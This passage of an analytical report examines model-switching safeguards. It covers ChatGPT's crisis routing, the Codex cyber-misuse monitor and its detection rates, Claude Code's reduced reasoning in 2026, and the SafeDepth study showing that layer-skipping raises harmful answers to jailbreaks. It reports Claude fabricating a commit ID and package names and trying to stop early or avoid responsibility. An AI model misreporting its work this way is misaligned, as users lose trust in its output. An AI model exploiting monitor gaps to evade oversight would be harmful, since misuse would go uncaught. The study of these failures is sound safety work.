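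A detector's recall, $r$, is the share of crisis messages that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of all other messages that it flags. If a share $p$ of messages are crisis messages, then the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detector, so the table uses three invented ones.

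| Recall | False-alarm rate | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 540 | 60 | 9,994 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 540 | 60 | 999 | 35% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 420 | 180 | 100 | 81% |

The detector in the first row classifies 99% of ordinary messages correctly, but it still raises more than 18 false alarms for each crisis it catches. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could flag at most one ordinary message in about 1,850. The third detector almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses three times as many crises as the others. OpenAI's post compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

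Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many users. Someone who sends 100 ordinary messages in a week has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm if the rate is 0.1%, and a 63% chance if it is 1%. These figures assume that false alarms occur at random. In practice, they will fall mostly on people who write to ChatGPT about their feelings, who are also the most likely to care which model answers.

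The broader trigger changes what counts as an error. Suppose 2% of messages touch on an emotional topic. A router that switches all of them will make 20,000 switches per million messages, and at most 3% of those switches will involve a crisis. Nearly all the rest are false alarms under the definition in OpenAI's September announcement, but intended switches under Turley's. An auditor has to know which definition the operator uses before counting errors.

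The figure of 600 is uncertain because OpenAI has to detect these messages to count them. If its method wrongly flagged 0.03% of ordinary messages, those mistakes would add about 300 to the count. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

### Suspected cyber misuse in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level and called the decision precautionary.

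Requests for help with an attack can look exactly like requests for help with defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from an intruder who has stolen it. Even an excellent classifier could not always distinguish the two from the wording of the request.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first decides whether the text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether it is harmful or high-risk dual-use work, which could serve defence or attack. OpenAI uses these judgments to block unsafe content, send some traffic to a less capable model, and identify accounts for further investigation.

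OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the second stage on difficult examples that experts had labelled, including some that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The second stage had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1% on users' prompts, and a recall of 88.8% and a precision of 24.1% on the model's responses. Those precision figures mean about 1.7 false alarms for every correctly flagged prompt and 3.1 for every correctly flagged response.

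If the two stages made independent errors, they would together catch about 70% of the dangerous prompts in such a test. The monitor checks again when the model responds, so it probably misses less than 30% of dangerous exchanges. Its precision on live traffic is harder to guess, because dangerous requests and borderline ones are both rarer there, and these differences push precision in opposite directions (down and up, respectively).

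How much protection the switch gives also depends on how much less an attacker can do with the fallback, and here the evidence is mixed. The fallback was GPT-5.2. OpenAI ran 11 simulated network attacks on both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2. The newer model completed 10 and the older one 7. (The system card's headline rates, 80% and 47%, exaggerate the gap, because they count four scenarios that OpenAI didn't run on GPT-5.2-Thinking as failures.)

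Irregular, an outside security company, got a different result. In its tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 100% of the network attack challenges and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86%. GPT-5.2-Thinking also did better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, by 80% to 72%, and the two tied at evading detection. Irregular ran the models with different software around them, so the differences may not be due to the models alone. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that switching an attacker to GPT-5.2 makes the attacker much less capable. GPT-5.2-Thinking followed OpenAI's cyber policy slightly more reliably, which is another, smaller benefit of the switch.

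### One request or the whole account

A request-level switch moves only the flagged request to the fallback model, while an account-level switch moves all of an account's requests there after enough suspicious activity, even a request to rename a variable. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company began largely with account-level checks. Affected users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to move to request-level checks in most cases, partly because it recognised that joining wouldn't suit everyone.

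Account-level checks let the operator combine weak signals from many requests. This helps because, according to the system card, the most serious cyber operations are long campaigns, and no single request need look alarming. But false alarms also accumulate. A developer who sends 200 harmless requests a day to a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would trigger an average of 1.4 false alarms a week. Under request-level switching, one or two requests would get a weaker answer. If a single flag moved the whole account, the developer would have a 75% chance of losing the better model at some point in the week, assuming the errors are independent. If it took three flags, the chance would be 17%.

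Some users were soon switched to GPT-5.2 without an explanation. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes one case. The user had been working with Codex since the morning of February 12. In the afternoon the tool became much slower and its answers felt different. He switched on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field, the part of each response record that names the model that produced it.

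He could not have known from his impressions alone which model was answering, because a slow answer could mean either a switch or a busy server. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, somebody had complained that the new model seemed about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day load was the cause. The model field showed which model had answered, but not why the switch had happened. He later wrote that it had happened again even though he had verified his identity.

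A bug may have caused part of the trouble. In another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that OpenAI had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse because of a bug and appeared to have fixed it. This account is second-hand and does not say how many people the bug affected or for how long. *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer whose work is wrongly flagged cannot tell whether the cause is a bug or a cautious threshold.

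The missing notices made this harder to sort out. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, only the latest alpha version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of a switch. OpenAI expected to add the message to its other clients within days. Until then, most users could confirm a switch only if they suspected one, knew that logs existed and recognised the model's name in them. One commenter in usefulposter's thread compared the rerouting to theft because he was paying for one model and had never agreed to a worse one.

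### Safeguards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI changed this approach for GPT-5.6. When a request needs a closer look, Codex displays a message that begins "This request requires additional safety checks". The user can wait for the selected model's answer or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises on a help page that Codex won't silently switch models through this control. A false alarm now mostly makes the user wait longer, and users who choose a quicker answer from Luna know they are switching models.

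OpenAI still runs account-level checks. A user who sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology in a short time can trigger extra checks on all their requests to the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. OpenAI designed these checks to cover ChatGPT and Codex together, so a morning of security work in Codex could slow down a ChatGPT question about cooking that evening. The checks end after a while, but new activity that looks risky extends them. A user can report a mistake with the thumbs-down button, although this doesn't lift the checks immediately.

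The promise about silent switching applies to that particular control. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety, even for the subscribers who lost automatic switching in September 2026.

When OpenAI blocks requests to its most dangerous models through its API, the interface developers' programs use to call the models, it returns an error instead of switching to a fallback model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which the company classifies as High, and GPT-6 Cyber, which is one level higher, at Critical. The page says that if suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access for seven days, and requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Developers can't mistake this error for a poor answer, and their software can respond to it.

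A company that builds a product on these models can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI suspend only the suspicious user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one customer could interrupt the service for all the others. Organisations whose data OpenAI agrees not to retain also face checks on individual requests, presumably because OpenAI can't review their traffic later.

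### What each mistake costs

When ChatGPT fails to detect that a person is in crisis, that person stays with whichever model they had selected. The harm depends on how much worse that model is than the fallback, so it has probably shrunk since OpenAI improved the default model. A false alarm gives someone a more guarded answer to one message. This usually does little harm, but a grieving person who feels that ChatGPT has suddenly turned cold may stop talking about the subject.

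When Codex misses a dangerous request, a capable model may help with an attack. Most such attempts would probably achieve little, but a successful one could harm thousands of people who have never used Codex. The harm from a false alarm also varies widely. It might irritate a hobbyist for an afternoon, but if an engineer is fixing a vulnerability in a hospital's network, the switch takes computation away from a safety-critical request, so the false alarm is itself a safety failure.

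A simple rule connects these costs with the detector's precision. Let $q$ be the probability that a flag is correct, $B$ the harm that a correct switch prevents and $H$ the harm that a wrong one causes. Switching is worthwhile on average when

$$q\,B > (1-q)\,H.$$

For the detector with 5% precision, this holds as long as the harm $H$ from a wrong switch is less than about one-eighteenth of the benefit $B$ from a correct one. Most people would accept many slightly stiff answers in exchange for one better answer to a suicidal person. For the Codex monitor's 24.1% precision on responses, the limit is about one-third. This looser limit may still be harder to meet, because an account-level switch can make $H$ a week of worse work, and $B$ is small if GPT-5.2 is nearly as useful to an attacker as GPT-5.3-Codex. The case for the switch therefore seems stronger in ChatGPT, even though its detector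 is much less precise.

OpenAI's system card lists limited precision among the remaining risks because wrongly flagged conversations fill the review queue and can delay the discovery of a real attacker. A lower threshold flags more attackers, but past some point reviewers fall behind and can miss them.

### Whether to tell the user

A user who knows about a switch can adjust to it. For example, a programmer might check GPT-5.2's patch more carefully or wait before starting a difficult task. Notices also help the operator. If thousands of people doing ordinary web development learn that a cyber safeguard has moved them to another model, some will report it within minutes, and engineers can immediately look for an over-flagging bug. Notifying users is also fairer to those who paid for a particular model.

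The argument against notices is that they also tell people who are misusing a model that their request was flagged, and repeated notices would reveal something about which requests are flagged. Similarly, OpenAI left some details of its cyber safeguards out of the public system card because attackers might find them useful.

OpenAI's own choices fit this argument poorly. Determined adversaries are most likely to study the safeguard against cyber misuse, yet OpenAI promised notices there within days. In conversations involving distress, where adversaries are rarest, ChatGPT switched people to another model without telling them. Codex's logs also included the model's name, so silence about the switch hid little from a skilled attacker, who would probably check them, though an ordinary customer probably wouldn't.

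Turley said that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked, but this is a poor substitute for a notice because the user must first suspect a switch. The router also chooses a model for each message, so the question may go to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling answer. If, as Lex's tests suggested, questions about the model's persona could trigger the safety model, asking might even cause a switch.

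The operator can avoid much of the conflict by disclosing which model answered but not why it switched. OpenAI can tell a Codex user that GPT-5.2 wrote an answer without revealing which rule the request triggered, what the threshold was or whether someone is investigating the account. An abuser learns a little from this, but would learn about as much from an error message or a refusal.

In ChatGPT, the wording of a notice about switching models matters more than whether the switch is secret. A notice that appears only when the system detects a possible crisis could feel like a diagnosis, and sometimes a wrong one. ChatGPT could avoid this by showing the model's name on every answer. If the router switched models for someone writing about a bad week, they would see a small label change but no message saying that a classifier had flagged them as distressed.

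## Reasoning effort in Claude Code, February to April 2026

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users got worse work from a model they had chosen themselves. Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. Another possible cause, suggested by evidence from users' sessions, is that the model decided not to reason on some turns when it should have.

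### What the effort setting controls

Claude Code handles a task as a chain of requests to the model, one for each step, such as reading a file, running a search or editing a line. With adaptive thinking, Claude decides at every step whether to reason and for how long. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that adaptive thinking became the default on February 9, with the model Opus 4.6. Claude Code also sends an effort level with each request, which makes the model more or less inclined to reason. Claude Code chooses this level unless the user does.

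Anthropic's developer page *Effort* explains that a lower effort level reduces tool calls, such as file reads and searches, and shortens answers as well as reasoning, so Claude may edit a file after reading less of the code around it. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), effort also influences how many steps Claude takes before it checks back with the user.

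None of these controls guarantees that Claude will reason on a given turn. The output cap sets only a maximum, and it applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the cost of a whole task. Anthropic now says that Claude can skip reasoning at every effort level, including the highest, particularly on requests that only process the result of a tool call. Claude also tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic said that Claude "always thinks" at the two highest levels.

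The fixed budgets that adaptive thinking replaced capped how much reasoning Claude could do, but they had no minimum either. Anthropic warned that Claude might not use the full budget.

### The lower default

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high. Some users complained that Claude occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent at medium effort on most tasks, but it responded much faster and users' allowances lasted longer. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4.

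This was a deliberate trade-off, and the software did what its designers intended. In the terms of the formula for selectors, Anthropic raised λ, the price of computation, for everyone who had not chosen a level. Whether it chose well depends on which tasks got worse. Suppose medium effort costs nothing on 90 tasks in 100 and lowers the success rate on the other ten from 80% to 60%. The average falls by only two points, but a user who mostly has tasks of the harder kind sees failures double. (These figures are invented, because Anthropic has not published its own.)

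Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises effort to high for one turn. Most users still kept effort at medium.

Anthropic doesn't explain why most users kept the medium setting, but there are several likely reasons. Its release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, recommended medium as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", so users who read them had little reason to change it. A bad answer a week later wouldn't show that the setting was the cause. One person who replied to Cherny said he hadn't known about the change until the quality of the output collapsed, and that he lost about a day of work. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not change the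 default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, a related product. Many other users probably did well on medium. That most users kept the setting is therefore weak evidence that they preferred it.

Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and dated its reversal to April 7. However, the release notes for the version that reversed it, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, list the higher default only for Team and Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through an API key or a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) announces that the default for Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 "is now high (was medium)". For these subscribers, the lower default seems to have lasted about two weeks longer than the postmortem implies.

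### The bug that discarded reasoning

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the reason for an edit at step 10 is still available at step 40. Anthropic's servers also cache the history, which makes each new request faster and cheaper. When a session has been inactive for a while, the servers drop it from the cache and must process the whole history again at the next message. On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make this reprocessing cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would clear the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping it.

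Instead, Claude Code cleared the reasoning on every later turn of that session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude Code also cleared the reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

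The bug discarded Claude's reasoning a turn later without changing the reasoning budget, so it could affect even users who had set effort to max. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quoted on April 14, complained that for two weeks Claude Code had been "extremely sloppy" and had repeated mistakes at max effort. The bug could explain his experience, but the lower default can't, because he wasn't using it.

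The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) used them routinely. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, he wrote that he had 11 open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in them than in fresh sessions. An evaluation made up of short, uninterrupted tasks would never have triggered the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

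### The 25-word limit

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To counter this, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. Claude was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more.

Anthropic added the new instruction deliberately but did not intend it to lower quality. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no sign of harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

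A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks and Claude normally completes 70% of them. The difference between two independent runs then varies by about 2.9 percentage points by chance, so a three-point drop would look like noise. With 2,000 tasks, the variation is half as large. Running many evaluations also makes it more likely that one of them will show a drop by chance, although the same drop in two models is less likely to be an accident.

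Anthropic has not explained how the instruction made Claude's work worse. Text that Claude writes between tool calls stays in the conversation, so the limit may have kept Claude from writing notes that would have helped it at later steps.

### What users found in their logs

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 of these records, which contain 234,760 tool calls made between January 30 and April 1. Claude wrote the analysis at benvanik's request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Both evidently describe the same data, so they are not independent evidence.

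| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The logs record these events directly, so the numbers don't depend on guesses about hidden reasoning. In the logs, Claude prepared less and less before editing, and the user stopped it increasingly often.

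The amount of reasoning is harder to measure, because Claude Code phased out the visible reasoning text in early March, and by March 12 it was gone from all of these logs. Each block still had a signature, which McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes as the reasoning in encrypted form. In the 7,146 blocks with both text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The analysis used this relationship to estimate the length of 10,725 blocks without text. By this method, the median block length fell from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. From March 12 it was about 600.

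In his first reply, on April 6, Cherny wrote that hiding the text changed only the display, and that Claude might have mistaken the missing text in the logs for a lack of reasoning. This objection is reasonable, but it can't explain the main result, because the estimates come from signatures and most of the drop happened in February, when the text was still visible.

The introduction of adaptive thinking on February 9 is a better explanation for the drop. The baseline ends the day before, so the analysis compares two ways of allocating reasoning and possibly two models. The drop may also come partly from measuring the median reasoning block. According to AWS's documentation, adaptive thinking automatically lets Claude reason between tool calls. If Claude spread the same amount of reasoning over more blocks, the median block would shrink. The analysis doesn't give the total reasoning per task.

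The user's work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Calculating from the published percentages gives only about 1,160 edits in the good period and more than 14,000 in each later period. The February records also contain 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model. A prompt normally requires at least one request, so some records are probably missing, which makes the reported 80-fold rise in requests from February to March unreliable.

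A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But benvanik built the script in response to such behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script was not yet running.

The logs still leave a problem for Anthropic's account. Estimated reasoning and files read per edit had both fallen sharply by late February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem. The lower default of March 4 barely shows in the estimates at all. (The analysis doesn't state whether this user had chosen his own effort level.)

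### Turns with no reasoning

About five hours after his first reply, Cherny posted again. He had read five transcripts submitted by a user. The sessions had sent high effort with every request, so the lower default had not caused the problem. Cherny wrote that the data pointed to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns". Claude had made up an API version number, part of a commit ID and a list of software packages. The turns with these fabrications "had zero reasoning emitted", while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

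This is stronger evidence than the log analysis because Cherny could see the effort level and the reasoning behind each turn. But the user had submitted those sessions because something went wrong, and Cherny did not report how many turns without reasoning were fine. If 60% of the turns had no reasoning, three fabrications scattered at random would all fall on such turns about 22% of the time. Five transcripts justify an investigation, but they can't show how often the model allocated too little reasoning or how much harm this did.

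Cherny suggested a setting that turned off adaptive thinking and gave Claude a fixed thinking budget instead. One user reported a huge improvement. Another soon sent in more bad sessions and concluded that the setting hadn't solved the problem. Both reports could be accurate, because the bug that discarded old reasoning was still active and the setting would not have fixed it.

Cherny wrote that his team was investigating the under-allocation with the people responsible for the model. Anthropic did not list the under-allocation among the three causes in the postmortem, or report there what the investigation found.

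### Telling the causes apart

| Possible cause | Dates | Affected | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking | From February 9 | Some turns, at any effort level | Reasoning tokens on each turn |
| Medium default | March 4 to April 7, apparently longer for Pro and Max | Users who had not chosen a level | Effort level of each request, and who chose it |
| Discarded reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Number of earlier reasoning blocks in each request, and tokens read from the cache |
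| Length limit | April 16 to 20 | Claude Code sessions with the new prompt | Version of the system prompt |

As with the misrouted Claude requests of 2025, the reports seemed inconsistent because users had different problems. A Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 and never changed the effort setting could have had three weeks of lower effort, then two weeks of lower effort with discarded reasoning, then a few days of lower effort with the length limit. A user who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed almost nothing until April 16. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

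An overall failure rate would not have separated the causes either. Suppose that in early April 80% of sessions run at medium effort and 30% have been idle for an hour. Claude normally fails on 10% of tasks, medium effort adds 3 percentage points, and the bug adds 6 in sessions that have been idle. The overall rate is 14.2%, but you can't tell from it which change did more damage. If Anthropic records effort and idle time, it can divide the sessions into four groups, with failure rates of 10%, 13%, 16% and 19%, and calculate both effects. The groups may differ in other ways, since people with hard tasks are more likely to raise the effort. Comparing the same session before and after its first idle hour would avoid much of that problem.

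Anthropic had at least one of these records, because Cherny confirmed the effort level from telemetry. It also quickly established that its API was unaffected, which suggested that the problem was in Claude Code and the products built on the same software. Users had less information. They have been able to log complete requests and responses since version 2.1.111, released on April 16, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). The API now also reports the number of reasoning tokens, as benvanik had asked.

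Reddit users pointed to another selector, which the postmortem leaves out. InfoQ reported that Claude Code hands some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs. One commenter noted that a person can correct a poor result during a conversation, but an automated pipeline may carry it through several more tasks before anyone notices.

### Was Anthropic saving computation?

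Many critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality because it was short of computing power. The company had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours, and Nolan noted that it had announced fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals. Anthropic said that it wanted to reduce waiting times and make users' allowances last longer, and that it never intentionally degrades its models.

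The known facts fit both accounts, because a change that saves tokens gives subscribers more use of their plans and also frees capacity on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's statement about its models is accurate in a narrow sense, since the models and the API stayed the same. But Anthropic did deliberately give many users less reasoning than before, and for someone with a difficult task the result could be as bad as if the model itself had been made worse.

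The charge of secrecy is only partly fair, because Anthropic announced the lower default in its release notes and in a dialog inside Claude Code, although many people missed it. Its handling of the complaints is easier to criticise. According to Fortune (2026), some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, several cancelled their subscriptions, and security professionals warned of dangerously poor code. On Hacker News, people objected that Anthropic had closed the public report of the problem while Cherny acknowledged a possible fault in a comment that few customers would see. Another commenter defended him, noting that new data had arrived between his two replies.

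Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations before every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

Similar bugs have continued to appear. In September 2026, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* counted eight fixes in a single release for cases in which Claude Code discarded cached text or reasoning. NUILab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits* lists Cherny's workaround as having no effect from Opus 4.7 onward. Anthropic has also made medium the default effort level again, for Opus 5.5. Because the company calibrates effort levels for each model, medium may not mean as little reasoning as it did in March.

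## Safety tests of models that skip computation

Claude Code users could see that less reasoning gave them worse code, but they had little chance to notice whether it also changed which dangerous requests Claude refused, because ordinary users rarely send any. Researchers can measure this by sending the same harmful requests to a system that saves computation and to its reference model, the unmodified model that always uses the full amount. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) compared four adaptive systems with their reference models this way, and all four adaptive systems gave harmful answers more often.

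### Four systems and their reference models

FlexiDepth lets Llama-3-8B skip layers by adding a small router and an adapter, without changing the model's own parameters. According to *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025), it skips 8 of the 32 layers and keeps full benchmark performance. DiffSkip (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) skips only a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. It decides whether to skip it for a given token based on how much the attention block has just changed that token.

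ARM and Plan-and-Budget run every layer of the model and vary the reasoning instead. *ARM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose among a direct answer, a short chain of reasoning, code, and a long chain of reasoning. *Plan and Budget* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt to split a request into sub-questions and a schedule to give each one a token budget, with larger budgets for the early ones.

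| System | Reference model | Test | Harmful answers, reference | Harmful answers, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiDepth | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% |
| DiffSkip | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 31.25% |
| ARM | Qwen2.5-Base-3B | StrongREJECT | 38.7% | 89.8% |
| Plan-and-Budget | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongREJECT | 1.6% | 21.3% |

Both tests measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a request it should refuse. WildJailbreak also disguises the requests. A classifier called WildGuard judged each complete answer.

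Li and Harris don't state how many WildJailbreak prompts they used, but it was probably 96. All ten rates they report for the main comparison correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 96, and no smaller total fits. If the total was 96, Llama gave 8 harmful answers, FlexiDepth 40 and DiffSkip 30. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4 to 16% for Llama, 32 to 52% for FlexiDepth and 23 to 41% for DiffSkip.

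Because each model received the same prompts, an auditor can compare results prompt by prompt, which is a better test than comparing intervals. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the adaptive system gave a harmful answer, and $c$ the number on which only the reference model did. If skipping made no difference, $b-c$ would typically differ from zero by about $\sqrt{b+c}$. For FlexiDepth, $b-c$ is 32 and $b+c$ can't exceed 48, so the increase is at least 4.6 times what chance would typically produce. For DiffSkip, it is at least 3.6 times. Although the sample is small, both increases are far too large to be due to chance.

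The results depend heavily on the choice of test, however. On StrongREJECT, FlexiDepth's rate of harmful answers rose only from 0.32% to 1.6%, consistent with an increase from 1 to 5 answers out of 313. An auditor who used only that test would have reported a minor problem.

An operator would have had even less warning from ordinary benchmarks. On six tests of knowledge and common sense, Llama averaged 66.3% and FlexiDepth 66.0%. On six tests that require longer answers, such as maths, programming and summaries, Llama averaged 47.5% and FlexiDepth 43.8%. An operator might accept the lower scores for a model that is cheaper to run, without suspecting that harmful answers to disguised requests had increased fivefold.

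### Restoring the skipped layers

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Li and Harris took one FlexiDepth checkpoint and forced it to run the layers it would otherwise skip, in one phase or both. They also measured needless refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Layers restored | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Needless refusals, XSTest |
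|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| During prefill | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| During decoding | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| During both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Restoring the layers during prefill removed most of the harmful answers, but it more than doubled the needless refusals. Restoring them during decoding did almost the opposite. Adding computation in only one phase therefore produced a system with a different mixture of errors from both the adaptive system and the full model. (The restored WildJailbreak rates fit 250 prompts rather than 96, so the first row probably comes from a different sample. The gap between prefill and decoding, 24 harmful answers against 91, doesn't depend on that row.)

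Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time. FlexiDepth can skip only layers 17 to 32, so they ran 48 experiments, restoring each of these 16 layers during prefill, during decoding and during both. With no layer restored, the harmful-response rate on these prompts was 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during prefill cut it to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 left it at 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 only during decoding made no difference. Restoring some layers raised the harmful-response rate.

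These rates are consistent with 32 prompts or a multiple of 32. If there were only 32, restoring layer 18 reduced the harmful answers from 16 to 7, while restoring layer 23 changed only one answer. The largest effect among 48 experiments is also probably partly due to luck, so the claim that layers differ is much safer than any ranking of them. The comparison is also weakened because restoring a layer adds computation only for the tokens that would have skipped it, so a layer that few tokens skip will show little effect whatever it does.

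Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety rises steadily with computation. To look for an explanation, Li and Harris trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal state at the last prompt token. The classifier at layer 16 ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. FlexiDepth starts skipping only after that layer, so the model's internal state usually contains the information that a request is harmful before skipping begins.

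Recognizing a prompt as dangerous does not seem to be enough to make the model refuse. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still registered as dangerous at layer 20 but ended in a harmful answer. In a separate test, Li and Harris changed a single later decision to run or skip a layer and held everything else fixed. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one, while 170 refusals did not change. A plausible explanation is that some later layers push the model toward refusing and others toward following the instruction, so skipping a layer could move the answer in either direction.

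### Training a router to keep refusals

Li and Harris used these findings to build SafeDepth, which also runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and leaves the model's parameters frozen. It can skip any of the 32 layers. When a token skips a layer, it passes instead through an adapter, a small network trained to imitate that layer. Li and Harris trained the adapters first, then trained the router in two stages.

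The first stage trains the router and adapters together on ordinary instructions and contains nothing specific to safety. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{I}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{comp}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{comp}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the next token, the second penalises disagreement with the full model's predictions, and the third penalises running layers. The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{comp}}$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the general formula for selectors. With this stage alone, the system gave harmful answers to 46.8% of WildJailbreak prompts, which suggests that imitating the full model on ordinary text may not preserve its refusals.

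The second-stage search starts with harmful requests that the first-stage router handles badly. It reverses the router's decision at one layer for every prompt token, then generates the whole answer again. If the new answer is safe, the search checks that layer token by token to find which decisions mattered. It tries both skipping more and skipping less, keeps the changes that yield a safe and complete answer, and trains the router to prefer them. Harmless requests serve as controls, so that the router doesn't just learn to produce refusals.

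| Measure | Full Llama | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
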